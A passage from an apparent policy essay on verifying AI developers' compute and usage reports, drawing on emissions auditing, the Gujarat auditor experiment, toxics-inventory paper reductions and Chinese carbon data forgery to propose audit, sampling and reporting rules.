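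The law should also limit what companies can redact. The House bill allows redactions for cybersecurity, public safety, national security and compliance with other federal laws, and it requires companies to briefly identify and justify each one. Trade secrets aren't on that list, but keeping them off will probably be hard once developers start lobbying. If Congress adds them, it could at least require a public statement of which kinds of evidence are missing and which conclusions depend on them. METR obtained such a statement from Anthropic by agreement.

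## Checking the figures independently

A regulator that receives unredacted figures still needs some reason to believe them. Emissions regulators rely mostly on outside firms that check companies' reports, though some power stations also have meters whose readings go to the government.

### What an assurance provider does

Suppose a developer reports a billion GPU-hours of inference for a quarter. An assurance provider, often called an auditor or verifier, would first find out how the company produced the number, including which software records each job and who can edit the records. It would then test the company's controls, or safeguards against error. It might try to change an old log entry without edit permission, or check that someone investigated whenever the log and the cloud bill did not match.

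If the controls work, the auditor can examine fewer records. The auditor compares a sample of log entries with evidence that the reporting team didn't produce, such as a cloud company's invoice, and recomputes the total from the raw log.

The auditor first sets a materiality level, the size of error that could change a reader's decision. This is often 5% of the total, which here would be 50 million GPU-hours, or about 23,000 chips running all quarter. If the errors in the sample suggest that the whole log is off by 10 million GPU-hours, the auditor can approve the figure. If they suggest 60 million, the company must correct the figure or the auditor must state that it is materially wrong.

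One materiality level for the whole report works better for carbon than for AI. A 5% error in a factory's emissions matters equally whichever boiler it came from. But the missing 23,000 chips might all be running agents that do AI research, and could account for most of the developer's internal deployment. An auditor of AI deployment would need a much lower level for internal inference than for the total, just as financial auditors use lower levels for sensitive items such as directors' pay.

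For limited assurance, the auditor mainly interviews staff and looks for numbers that seem unusual. It then reports that it found nothing to suggest a material error. For reasonable assurance, the auditor tests controls and records in much more depth and states that the figures are correct in all material respects. Even then, staff who work together to forge records can deceive the auditor.

Three international standards cover independent checks of emissions figures. ISO 14064-3, last revised in 2019, is common among engineering firms. Accountants have used ISAE 3410, which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board issued in 2012. The board's new standard, ISSA 5000, will replace ISAE 3410. It covers all kinds of sustainability reports and applies to reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. People outside the accounting profession can use it if they meet equivalent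 rules on ethics and quality.

None of the three has rules for GPU-hours or agents. An accountant could check those under ISAE 3000, the board's general standard for information outside financial accounts. But ISAE 3000 requires suitable criteria, meaning definitions clear enough for two competent people to measure the same thing and get similar answers. If two engineers can look at the same servers and correctly count 1,000 and 41,000 agents, an auditor has nothing to check either count against, so the accounting standard has to come before the audits.

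### Approved plans and continuous meters

The EU Emissions Trading System gives companies less freedom than most disclosure rules, because each tonne emitted costs money. Before a plant can operate, its owner has to submit a monitoring plan that lists the plant's fuels, meters and calculations. A national authority has to approve the plan and any significant change to it. The largest plants generally have to measure their main fuels to within 1.5%.

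Every year a verifier compares the plant's report with the approved plan and must reach reasonable assurance. The materiality level is 5% for most plants and 2% for those that emit more than 500,000 tonnes a year. National accreditation bodies license the verifiers and sometimes accompany them on site visits.

An approved plan would settle many arguments about AI figures in advance. The developer would state in the plan how it converts chips into H100-equivalents, how it counts sub-agents and how it labels jobs with two purposes. At the end of the quarter, the auditor would only have to check whether the developer had followed the plan. Without a plan, the auditor would have to judge whether each method was reasonable, and by then the developer would know which method gave the most convenient result.

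The US Acid Rain Program, which began in 1995 to reduce sulphur dioxide from power stations, relies on direct measurement. Large coal-fired units must have instruments in the smokestack that sample the gas at least every 15 minutes, and their operators send hourly data to the EPA each quarter. Operators test the instruments daily with gas of a known concentration. Once or twice a year, testers compare the readings with those from a separate reference method. If an instrument tends to read low, the operator has to scale its readings up.

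Operators also have to fill any gap in the data with substitute values, which rise the more often the meter is out of action. A company therefore can't lower its reported emissions by neglecting the meter.

AI regulators should copy that rule. If a developer couldn't show what some of its chips had been doing, the regulator could count the unexplained chip-hours as internal AI research. This would fit Westover and Sheffield's preference to err towards counting work as improving capabilities. It would also give developers a strong reason to keep complete logs.

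The daily calibration test may also have an equivalent. An auditor could open ordinary customer accounts, send a known number of tokens through them, and look for those tokens in the developer's log. This would reveal whether the log had dropped some customer traffic, but not whether the logging software had never covered a group of chips.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* outlines a way to check a company's figures without relying only on a log the company runs itself, much as a meter in a smokestack checks reported emissions. Devices called taps would copy the traffic on a data centre's network, and a secure auditing environment would re-run some of the work to check that the company had described it truthfully. Only a report in an agreed format would leave that environment, which would protect trade secrets. The author expects cryptographic proofs to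 replace the re-running if they become practical.

Re-running one job in a thousand would add only about 0.1% to the compute bill if the jobs were of similar size. Installing and guarding taps at every site would cost more. Models usually generate text partly at random, so the company would also have to record the random choices for the auditor to reproduce the output. Even then, rounding differences between chips can change the result slightly.

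### The Gujarat experiment

Most figures in emissions reports don't come from meters, so their accuracy depends on the people who prepare and check them. Some of the best evidence on what makes those people honest comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. From 1996, Gujarat required plants in highly polluting industries to get an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose its auditor, paid the fee and could hire a different auditor the following year.

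Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system for two years. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose 233 for the new rules, while the other 240 kept the old ones. For the 233 plants, they made these changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
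- Auditors received a flat fee from a central pool of money, high enough to cover the cost of taking proper measurements.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges visited a random sample of the plants soon after the auditors and measured the same pollutants again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those from the re-checks.

The engineers also took readings at plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (dust and soot), but the engineers found that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings were just under the limit.

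Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a pollution limit. This improvement can't have come only from bringing in more honest firms, because some firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully at the plants under the new rules.

The plants responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old rules, on a scale that combines several air and water pollutants. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. This makes sense because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, which were now more likely to appear in the audit reports.

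The old arrangement gave auditors little reason to be honest. A plant could replace an auditor who reported a violation, and nobody routinely checked the readings when an auditor reported none. Audits often sold for less than it cost to measure properly, which suggests that many plants wanted only a certificate and didn't much care how the auditor got the numbers.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how well random assignment would have worked without the re-checks or the central fee. A regulator who copied only the cheapest part might get much less of the benefit. The experiment also doesn't show that every auditor chosen by its client will lie. Companies in the EU trading system choose and pay their verifiers too, but those verifiers can lose their accreditation.

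AI audits would share some of the problems of Gujarat's old system, in a smaller market. A specialist firm that audited all five of the largest developers would lose about a fifth of its income if one of them dropped it. Only a handful of firms might be able to do the work, and some of them would sell other services to the same developers. Random assignment would help less with so few firms. It would be better for the regulator to assign the auditors, pay them from a levy on developers, and send a second team to repeat part of each audit.

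Repeat checks could be more precise for AI than for plant emissions. The engineers in Gujarat measured a plant's pollution on a different day from the auditor, so some differences between their readings did not mean the auditor had misreported. A second AI auditor could examine the same log entries months later, if the law required developers to keep them.

Current law falls far short of this. California's SB 53 requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but doesn't require an independent audit. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as trusting companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence while giving public bodies power to check their claims. It concludes that California will have to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing AI.

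### Checking the labels

VCAD is the most developed plan for auditing AI compute. Lifland says the auditor has to confirm both that the compute it can see matches the claimed shares and that the company isn't using other compute hidden from the auditor. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) is optimistic about both checks. It lists the amount of compute and its division between training and inference among the things inspectors could verify now or in the near future.

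A company might log a job as safety research when it really makes models more capable. To help catch this, Dean and Larsen suggest that the company describe in each report perhaps 30 projects it has classed as unrelated to capabilities, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they use. A project that uses ten times as much compute as another is ten times as likely to appear. Financial auditors use a similar method so that large invoices get more attention.

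If a fraction f of this compute has the wrong label, the chance that at least one of the 30 projects does is

1 − (1 − f)^30.

The chance of finding at least one wrong label in a sample of 30 is 96% if a tenth of the compute is mislabelled, but only 45% if 2% is. If all 30 labels are right, an auditor can be 95% confident that less than about 10% of the compute in the category is mislabelled. Even a 10% error would be small in Dean and Larsen's example, where research unrelated to capabilities takes only 4% of the company's compute, so a tenth of it would be 0.4% of the total.

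Dean and Larsen imagine a report every two weeks, which would mean 780 sampled projects a year. If all of them were labelled correctly, the auditor could put the mislabelled share of the category below about 0.4%, assuming the company had labelled jobs the same way all year.

But the calculation assumes that an auditor can recognise a wrong label. If two experts disagree about one project in ten, the auditor can't find out which of them is right by taking a larger sample. Westover and Sheffield therefore want a definition simple enough that reasonable experts would agree on most cases, even if they disagree about how much a project improves a model. A short project description may also leave out a detail that would have changed the auditor's mind.

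AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that inspectors start with the jobs that use the most compute. This is sensible for research, since a few large experiments can account for much of the total. It would work less well for counting agents, because a developer may have millions of short runs. An error in how the software counts sub-agents could affect all of them without making any one run look unusual.

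### Finding missing chips

Sampling the log can't reveal a job that was never in it. Accountants call this the problem of completeness. Open Exam Prep's study guide *4.4 Sampling, Analytics, and Estimates* describes the standard way to find unrecorded sales, in which the auditor starts with shipping documents and looks for the matching entries in the accounts.

An auditor could start with chip purchases, cloud contracts and electricity records. Suppose the computers at a site draw an average of 200 megawatts and the developer's log lists 100,000 H100s there. Epoch AI allows 1,453 watts for each H100, including its share of the server and networking equipment, so the listed chips could draw at most about 145 megawatts. The auditor would ask what was using the other 55 megawatts. Because chips seldom draw their full power, the gap would probably be larger.

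Electricity use is too imprecise a measure to reveal a small omission, though. A thousand unreported H100s would draw about 1.5 megawatts, and a change in how heavily the other chips were used could easily hide that. The auditor would have to compare serial numbers or the cloud company's own records.

Checking a developer's own sites would not reveal work done elsewhere. A developer could pay another company to generate training data on that company's chips and import the data. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that developers agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on customers' data. It also suggests giving auditors nearly the same access as trusted employees. If the penalties for cheating were harsh enough, interviewing potential whistleblowers and protecting them legally might be sufficient to verify how a company used its compute.

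Whistleblowers are useful here because a company hiding 50,000 chips still needs staff to order them, connect them and run jobs on them. But those staff may not know that the official report leaves out the chips they work on, so the law should let them see the part of the report that should cover those chips.

Dean and Larsen also want each report to state explicitly that the company isn't using outside compute to get around the rules. The disclosures would list any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, with an estimated error rate. They would first appear in the safety framework that SB 53 already requires, then move to documents that carry real legal liability, such as financial filings. Dean and Larsen expect this to make companies check themselves more carefully, because chief executives and boards would want to be sure they weren't signing something false.

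### The 6% estimate

Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version of VCAD is robust enough to verify a slowdown in AI development, since companies subject to a slowdown would have strong reasons to evade it. They estimate that additional auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even under heavy pressure to cheat.

This figure is based on an argument about how companies might cheat and how auditors could respond, not on trial audits in which someone hid compute and measured how much the auditors missed. Dean and Larsen published the plan quickly because they consider the situation urgent, and they are not very confident in any given detail. The estimate is useful as a target, but it is not a measured error rate like the ones from Gujarat.

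If the error is 6% of total compute, it would be about 71,000 H100-equivalents for Anthropic at the end of 2025, on Epoch AI's central estimate. How much this matters depends on how the government uses the figures. An error of 6% is close to the usual materiality level for emissions and would be acceptable in a report on the general scale of deployment. But under the 15% cap on capabilities research that Dean and Larsen propose, a company could use 21% of its compute for that research without the auditors noticing, which is two fifths more than the limit.

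A developer could test the estimate by having one team hide jobs in the company's log while an outside auditor tries to find them. Repeating this with different kinds of concealment would give an error rate for each. The team hiding the jobs would have to include people who know the company's systems well, since an easy test would overstate the auditor's accuracy.

### Traffic that leaves no transcript

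Some customers who send models sensitive text, such as source code or medical records, pay for zero data retention (ZDR), under which the provider doesn't store their prompts or the model's answers. VCAD's log would therefore have no transcripts for these customers. It would still record each account's tokens and GPU-hours, so the totals would be unaffected, but an auditor couldn't read the text to find out what the tokens were used for.

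A developer could exploit this by having a friendly company do AI research through a ZDR account and send back the results, because the log would show the company as an ordinary customer.

The size of this blind spot depends on how much compute serves customers. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of customer inference has no transcripts. In Dean and Larsen's example, customers use 19% of compute before the company shifts resources away from research, and 51% afterwards. Auditors could not read the text behind 5.7% of all compute before the shift and 15.3% after it. The problem would be worst when a cap was in force and companies had the most reason to cheat.

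Auditors could examine the customers instead. They could confirm that a company with a large zero-data-retention (ZDR) account exists, pays the normal price with its own money and has no undisclosed ties to the developer. A few accounts probably make up much of the traffic, so these checks might cover most of it at fairly low cost.

The developer could also run a classifier that labels each request and deletes the text, keeping only the label. The auditor would then have to check that the classifier was accurate and that the text had been deleted. A market already exists for something like the second check. *Vercel adds audited ZDR label for AI model providers* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the software company Vercel will award a label to providers whose zero data retention (ZDR) claims have passed an independent audit. A security firm examines the provider's code and infrastructure, tests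 how it handles live traffic and publishes the findings. Baseten, Modal and Wafer, three companies that run models for others, have begun their audits.

Customers might still object to a classifier that reports on them to a regulator, even if it gives only a one-word label. A law could reduce the intrusion by letting the developer report only totals for each label and by limiting the classifier to accounts above a certain size.

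### Methane from the air

Auditors start from a company's own records, so they may miss something the company doesn't know about. This happened with methane from the American oil and gas industry. The EPA's inventory estimates these emissions mostly by counting equipment, such as valves and compressors, and multiplying by the amount each type usually leaks.

*Assessment of methane emissions from the U.S. oil and gas supply chain* (Alvarez et al., 2018) estimated that the industry emitted 13 million tonnes of methane in 2015, or 2.3% of the gas it produced. That was about 60% more than the EPA's inventory. The paper based its estimate on measurements taken at whole facilities, mostly from the ground downwind, and checked the results against aircraft surveys of regions that produced about 30% of the country's gas.

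The likely reason is that the inventory missed emissions from abnormal conditions, such as a stuck valve or a tank hatch left open. Average leak rates for properly working equipment don't include these. A verifier who checked the inventory's arithmetic would have found it correct, because the error was in the assumptions behind it.

An AI log could similarly miss work that bypassed the recording software, perhaps on test machines or in an emergency. But outsiders have no equivalent of the methane plume to measure. Satellites can photograph a data centre's cooling equipment, and grid records may show how much electricity the centre uses, but neither shows whether it is training a model or running a million agents.

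### Estimating chips from outside

Epoch AI's estimates of developers' chip use are the closest equivalent to an aerial survey of emissions. For OpenAI, Epoch AI starts from the electrical capacity of the data centres the company uses, which OpenAI has disclosed as 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's new chips each year match the mix Nvidia was selling shortly before. It divides the added power among those chip types according to how much each chip draws, then converts the result into H100-equivalents.

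Several of the inputs are uncertain, so the model runs many times with different values. Epoch AI thinks there is a 90% chance that OpenAI's figures refer only to computing equipment. If they also include cooling and other overheads, OpenAI has fewer chips. The model also allows for rounding, possible errors in OpenAI's figures, and a delay between Nvidia selling a chip and OpenAI using it.

The central estimate for the end of 2025, based on power, is 1.74 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI checked this by dividing OpenAI's reported cloud spending by typical prices for chip time, and got 1.64 million. The two methods agreed less well for the end of 2024, with estimates of 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power.

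Epoch AI published estimates for five developers in September 2026. The last column below, calculated from those estimates, shows how far a developer whose compute exactly matched the central estimate could understate it and still report a figure within the 90% interval.

| Developer | Central estimate, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Understatement still within the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
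| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 36% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 29% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 39% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10% |

The estimate for SpaceXAI is the most precise because most of its chips were in two well-studied sites in Memphis. The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are wide because outsiders don't know how their parent companies divide chips between frontier AI and other work. A law requiring the parent companies to report that division would remove much of the uncertainty.

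These estimates are precise enough to expose a report that was wrong by half, but not by a tenth. They are also less independent than an aerial survey, because the estimate for OpenAI depends on the company's own power figures and the one for Anthropic starts from an internal OpenAI memo. The memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of OpenAI's, although Anthropic reportedly spent only about 42% as much on cloud computing that year. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added many chips late in the year or paid less for them, and uses a wider range of values to allow for errors in the memo.

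Company filings provide another check. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the filing put Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.9 billion. Most of this went to research and development, and less than a third is estimated to have gone to serving customers. In May, Epoch AI had cited reports that Anthropic would spend about $3 billion in the first quarter and $6 billion in the second, almost the same total.

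Matching the bill to a number of chips is harder. At $1.95 an hour, the typical price Epoch AI uses for Anthropic's chips in 2024, $8.9 billion would pay for an average of about 1.05 million H100-equivalents over six months. Epoch AI's central estimate is that Anthropic already had 1.19 million before those six months began, and it was adding more. Anthropic may have paid less than $1.95 an hour, or may have had fewer chips than the central estimate, since 1.05 million is well within the interval. An auditor could find out by comparing the invoices with the chip-hours in Anthropic's log.

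## How reported figures are gamed

An auditor comparing invoices with chip-hours needs to know whether the company would rather overstate or understate the figure. Polluters nearly always want a low figure, but an AI developer may want a high one for some readers and a low one for others.

Investors and customers tend to reward heavy use, but a regulator may respond to it with extra duties, more inspections or, if a government ever imposes a cap, an order to cut back. A company may therefore want to report a high figure to the public and a low one to the regulator. Zalando, for example, published a large user figure and then told a court that most of those users shouldn't be counted.

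| Figure | What investors and customers like to see | What a developer would rather show a regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens served to customers | High | Low |
| Compute used for internal AI research | Probably high, as a sign of fast progress | Low |
| Share of compute spent on safety | High | High |
| Serious incidents | Low | Low |

A developer would have less reason to misstate its customers' tokens if it had to give investors and regulators the same audited figure. Overstating the figure to please investors could push the developer over a regulatory threshold, while understating it would make the developer look smaller than its rivals. Without that requirement, the coding-agent developer in the earlier example could report about 1 trillion tokens a day to investors and about 66 billion effective tokens to the regulator, and both statements would be true. American tax law handles a similar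 problem by making companies reconcile the profit they reported to shareholders with the income they report for tax. An AI law could require a similar reconciliation whenever a developer publishes a usage figure that differs from the one it filed.

The restraint is weaker for inference used in internal research. Nobody buys that inference, so there are no sales records to compare the reported figure with, and a developer that under-reports it loses little more than a chance to boast. Under a cap like the one Dean and Larsen propose, that loss would be small compared with the benefit of under-reporting. For safety spending and incidents, both audiences give the developer a reason to misreport in the same direction, so reporting the same figure to both wouldn't restrain it at all.

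### Choosing what to report

From 1995, companies could record their greenhouse gas reductions in a voluntary registry at the US Department of Energy. The department's *Guidelines for Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting* (2006) report 417 participants up to the 2004 reporting year, including utilities, manufacturers and landfill operators.

GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, noted that the department cited public recognition and the possible financial value of early emissions cuts as incentives to report accurately, but both also gave participants a reason to exaggerate. In 2002 President Bush promised transferable credits to companies that could show real reductions. According to Lewis's *Comments on DOE Proposal to Rescind Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting Regulations* (2025), the department decided in 2005 that it had no authority to award them.

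*Strategic environmental disclosure* (Kim and Lyon, 2011) compared the reductions that electric utilities reported to the US Department of Energy's voluntary climate registry with their actual emissions. Taken together, participants reported reductions while their emissions rose, and emissions fell at utilities that did not participate. Grist's *Some disturbing findings on the U.S. DOE’s voluntary climate registry program* describes an early version of the study, which used eight years of registry data and the detailed fuel records utilities had to file with the federal energy regulator. Of 550 reports, 323 came from companies whose emissions had increased.

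Most of this gaming broke no rules. A company could report on the whole business or on selected projects. It could compare its emissions with those of any year from 1987 to 1990, an average of those years, or an estimate of what it would otherwise have emitted. Suppose a utility emitted 100 units in 1987 and 110 in 1989, and now emits 108. Its emissions have risen 8% since 1987 but fallen 2% since 1989. If it says it would have emitted 120 without its new projects, it can report a cut of 10%.

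NRDC, an American environmental group, found that by 1999 a hundred power companies had reported reductions from more than 450 projects, while the industry's emissions had risen 20% since 1990. The projects may still have been real, since a utility can build a wind farm and burn more coal if its customers use more electricity. But Kim and Lyon also found that taking part had no significant effect on changes in carbon intensity, which is hard to reconcile with large extra cuts.

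Developers that publish figures voluntarily have the same freedom. One could report a falling incident rate for its best-behaved product and leave out the product that is growing fastest. The remedy is to make every developer file the same figures for its whole corporate group, measured from a period the regulator chooses. Requiring an executive's signature wouldn't be enough to prevent selective reporting. The registry already made reporters certify their data, and its staff checked the arithmetic, but a selective report can pass both checks because every number in it is correct.

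### Reductions on paper

Mandatory reporting gives companies less choice over what they report, but they can still change how they count. Under a 1986 law, American manufacturers report their releases of listed chemicals to the Toxics Release Inventory, which the EPA publishes plant by plant. Reported releases fell by 46% between 1988 and 1999. In *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States*, Graham and Miller (2001) examined how much of that decline was real.

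Some reported changes were "paper changes", in which a plant altered its accounting but not its operations. A plant might classify an activity as on-site recycling one year and as "in-process recovery" the next. Plants didn't have to report in-process recovery, and the EPA's instructions didn't define the term, so each plant could decide what qualified.

The best estimate of the size of the problem comes from *Are toxics release inventory reductions real?* (Natan and Miller, 1998), which surveyed plants by telephone and found that half of the reductions in reported waste between 1991 and 1994 happened only on paper. The true share could be higher, since plant managers have little reason to admit this. But the survey covered waste, most of which plants recycle or treat rather than release, so it doesn't show that half of the 46% fall in releases was also fictitious.

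Changes in estimating methods could also make reported emissions look worse. In 1994 the paper industry's trade association adopted new methods that raised some mills' reported methanol emissions tenfold. Because the law let companies choose among several ways of estimating, even honest plants could report figures that weren't comparable from year to year.

*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the inventory with readings from the EPA's own air monitors. When plants reported large drops in emissions, the monitors did not always show similar drops. The paper also tested the plants' figures against Benford's law, which says that in many large sets of numbers, about 30% begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9. The figures for lead and nitric acid didn't fit this pattern, which suggests that they were inaccurate, but the test can't distinguish deliberate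 misreporting from careless estimates. *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (Zahren, Iverson and colleagues, 2014) applied the same law to lead reports from around the time of a change in the regulations and found that the data had improved.

The AI equivalent of in-process recovery would be a loosely defined category such as "safety research" or "product maintenance". Casper and colleagues warn of "safetywashing", or presenting work as safety work when it makes models more capable. They would require developers to give an auditable justification for each exemption, showing that the activity reduces risk without improving capabilities.

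The regulator should write the definitions, and a developer that changes how it classifies jobs should also apply the change to earlier quarters. Revising old figures is easier for AI than for chemicals, because a developer that has kept its logs can reclassify old jobs, while a factory can't go back and measure last year's emissions.

Companies can also lower their figures by moving work to someone else. A utility that sells a coal plant reports lower emissions, even if the new owner burns as much coal. In E&E News' *‘Unrig the data.’ How utilities embellish carbon cuts*, Tyson Slocum of the watchdog group Public Citizen called companies' voluntary reporting "haphazard" and wanted uniform federal standards. An AI developer might likewise lower its figures by passing research to an affiliate or a supplier.

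Consolidated accounts for the whole group would include affiliates again. Casper and colleagues also treat separate companies as one developer if they formally collaborate on a model. Suppliers need a different check. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes using allocation logs and billing records to audit how much compute a cloud provider has supplied to each customer. The proposal concerns export controls, but a regulator could compare the same records with a developer's report.

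*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes another check, in which inspectors add up the verified uses of a data centre's chips and compare the sum with what the chips could have done. If little is left over, the chips can't also have done a large hidden training run. But chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run that the operator declares as 10^25 operations may have taken 1.5 × 10^25. A third of the chips' work would be missing from the declaration for an innocent reason, and inspectors might mistake a hidden job for repetition. Casper and colleagues' rule of counting all the compute used would bring the repeated calculations into the declaration. The rule wouldn't expose a falsely labelled job, since relabelling a job leaves the total unchanged.

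### Good behaviour on measured days

The Clean Air Act requires American counties to keep particulate pollution below national limits. To save money, the EPA let many monitoring sites sample the air only once every six days. It published the schedule a year ahead, so anyone could look up which days would be sampled.

*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite images from 2001 to 2013 to measure particles in the air around sites that monitored pollution one day in six. The air was 1.6% cleaner on monitored days, while the five unmonitored days did not differ significantly from one another. Weather and traffic don't follow a six-day cycle, so it is hard to think of an innocent explanation. The gap disappeared when a site stopped monitoring, and there was none around sites that took samples every day.

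The average gap of 1.6% is small, about the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap was more than 7% when a county's recent pollution had come close to the legal limit, and almost zero when its air had recently been good. The evidence suggests that polluters briefly cut back on monitored days and didn't make up for it on other days.

Local governments may have helped. They can lose federal road money if a county stays over the limit, and across 346 cities and metropolitan areas they were 10% more likely to issue a public air-quality warning on a monitored day than on other days. These warnings ask people to pollute less. Large gaps were also more common in places with many wood-product manufacturers, which often run below full capacity and can probably choose when to increase production.

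Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, compared shutdowns at more than 1,300 American pollution monitors with the pollution alerts that local governments had issued from their own forecasts. If monitors tend to shut down when officials expect bad air, chance failures are an unlikely cause. The study found clusters of suspicious shutdowns in 14 metropolitan areas, but most areas showed no such pattern.

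A developer that reported on one week in each quarter could choose a favourable week or shift its compute to create one. If it used 60% of its compute for capabilities research for twelve weeks and 30% in the thirteenth, the true average would be about 58%, but a report on the last week would show 30%. Nothing suggests that Anthropic picked its week in July 2026 because it was favourable, but readers cannot rule it out.

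Developers should therefore report on the full period. The EPA had an excuse for sampling, because daily monitoring cost about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for sampling. A developer's scheduling software already records every hour, so a report on thirteen weeks costs little more than a report on one. Auditors still have to do some checks by hand, such as reading project descriptions to see whether the labels are right. They can't do this for every day, so they should choose dates at random after the quarter has ended.

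### Forged data

China's national carbon market began trading in 2021. In its first compliance period, it covered 2,162 enterprises and 4.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, according to China Daily. Dialogue Earth's *Environment ministry slams companies for falsified emissions data* reported that the environment ministry sent 31 inspection teams around the country from October to December that year. In March 2022, the ministry publicly accused four firms that checked or tested emissions data for power companies.

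The ministry said one consultancy had tampered with data, forged coal quality reports and advised power companies to submit fake coal samples, according to S&P Global. Reuters corrected its article *China slams firms for falsifying carbon data* to say that not every charge applied to every firm.

The motive came partly from the accounting rules. A power station's emissions depend on how much carbon its coal contains for each unit of heat. The rules set a high reference value, 0.03356 tonnes of carbon per gigajoule, and S&P Global (2022) reports that this value triggered the falsification. At the reference value, a plant that burned 20 million gigajoules of coal a year would report about 2.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. If a laboratory certified a lower but plausible value, for example 0.027, the plant would report about 2 million tonnes and need about half a million fewer permits, whether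 the laboratory had tested the coal or made the result up.

Regulators set harsh default values so that companies will measure properly, but the Chinese cases show that harsh defaults also reward forgery. Under the rule suggested earlier for AI, a regulator would count unexplained chip-hours as internal research, so a developer with missing records would also have a reason to invent some. Dropping the rule would be worse, since developers could then gain by losing their logs. Auditors should look hardest at records that a developer supplies late or to replace a default.

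As in Gujarat, the people paid to check the figures contributed to the misreporting. One remedy is to automate the measurement. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) studied what happened when China automated its air pollution monitors to prevent local tampering. Cities made the change on different days, which allowed 654 separate comparisons of readings just before and after it. Reported concentrations of PM10, a common measure of particulates, immediately rose by 35% and stayed up. If tampering explains the whole jump, the old reports had hidden about a quarter of the pollution.

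For AI, the equivalent is a log that software writes and copies to an outside party as each job runs, so that nobody can revise it at the end of the quarter, although a person would still have to write the labels.

Personal liability should also work best against forgery. A company that selects or reclassifies its figures can often say that it followed the rules, but an officer who signs a figure knowing that staff invented it has no such defence. The law should require officers to state how the figures were checked, since they could otherwise avoid liability by not asking. Whistleblower protection should cover people outside the developer too. In the Chinese cases, the people best placed to know about a fake sample may have worked for the laboratory or the consultancy, and for AI they might work for the auditor or the cloud company.

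### Just below the threshold

A plant has to report to the Toxics Release Inventory only if it manufactures or processes more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical in a year, or uses more than 10,000 pounds in another way. Suppose a plant uses 10,500 pounds of a solvent and releases 3,000. The next year it uses 9,900 pounds and releases 2,800. Its actual releases have fallen by 200 pounds, but its reported releases have fallen from 3,000 pounds to zero, because it no longer has to report.

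Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, measured this effect in Massachusetts, which collects more data than the federal programme. Plants there report how much of each chemical they use as well as how much they release, and the state asks those that stop reporting a chemical why. Bennear found that up to 40% of the apparent fall in toxic releases could have come from plants that dropped below the threshold. Analysts who sorted plants into four groups from cleanest to dirtiest could also put a plant in the wrong group up to 45% of the time.

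Both figures are upper limits, and they don't show how many plants cut their use on purpose to avoid reporting. Yang and colleagues found that some owners moved emissions to exempt power plants, which is better evidence of a response to the threshold itself. The damage to the regulator's trend data is the same whether or not plants meant to avoid reporting.

An AI threshold would cause similar trouble if a developer could avoid reporting by splitting its work among subsidiaries or falling below the threshold for a single quarter. Group-wide reporting and a delay before companies may leave the system would prevent most of this. The Massachusetts form suggests another rule, that a developer leaving the system should file a final report with its last figures and its reason for stopping. The regulator should then carry the last figure forward as an estimate in its published industry totals instead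 of counting the developer's compute as zero.

### When a share becomes a target

A figure can also mislead when nobody cheats. Casper and colleagues quote the economist Jón Danielsson: "Any statistical relationship will break down when used for policy purposes." Newspapers and campaigners used the Toxics Release Inventory to compile lists of top polluters, and Graham and Miller found that executives mainly wanted to get off the list before the next one came out. They chose quick fixes, such as new cleaning procedures and simple substitutions. The lists ranked plants by total pounds, so a company gained nothing extra by starting with its most dangerous chemicals. Between 1995 and 1999, releases of known or suspected carcinogens fell by 16% overall, but releases of formaldehyde, one of the three released in the largest amounts, rose by 22%.

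The share of compute used for safety would make an especially bad target. Suppose two developers each use 1,000 units of compute. One uses 60 of them on automated tests for dangerous behaviour. Researchers at the other find a better method that catches the same flaws with 10. The first developer reports 6% and the second 1%, so the developer with the better safety team appears to be neglecting safety. If the law required 5%, the second developer would have to use another 40 units on safety, and the easiest way would be to run the same tests again.

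Much safety work uses little compute, such as restricting what an agent has permission to do or deciding not to release a model. The share of compute used for safety can also fall while safety work expands. If a developer's total compute quadruples in a year and its safety compute doubles, a 6% share drops to 3%.

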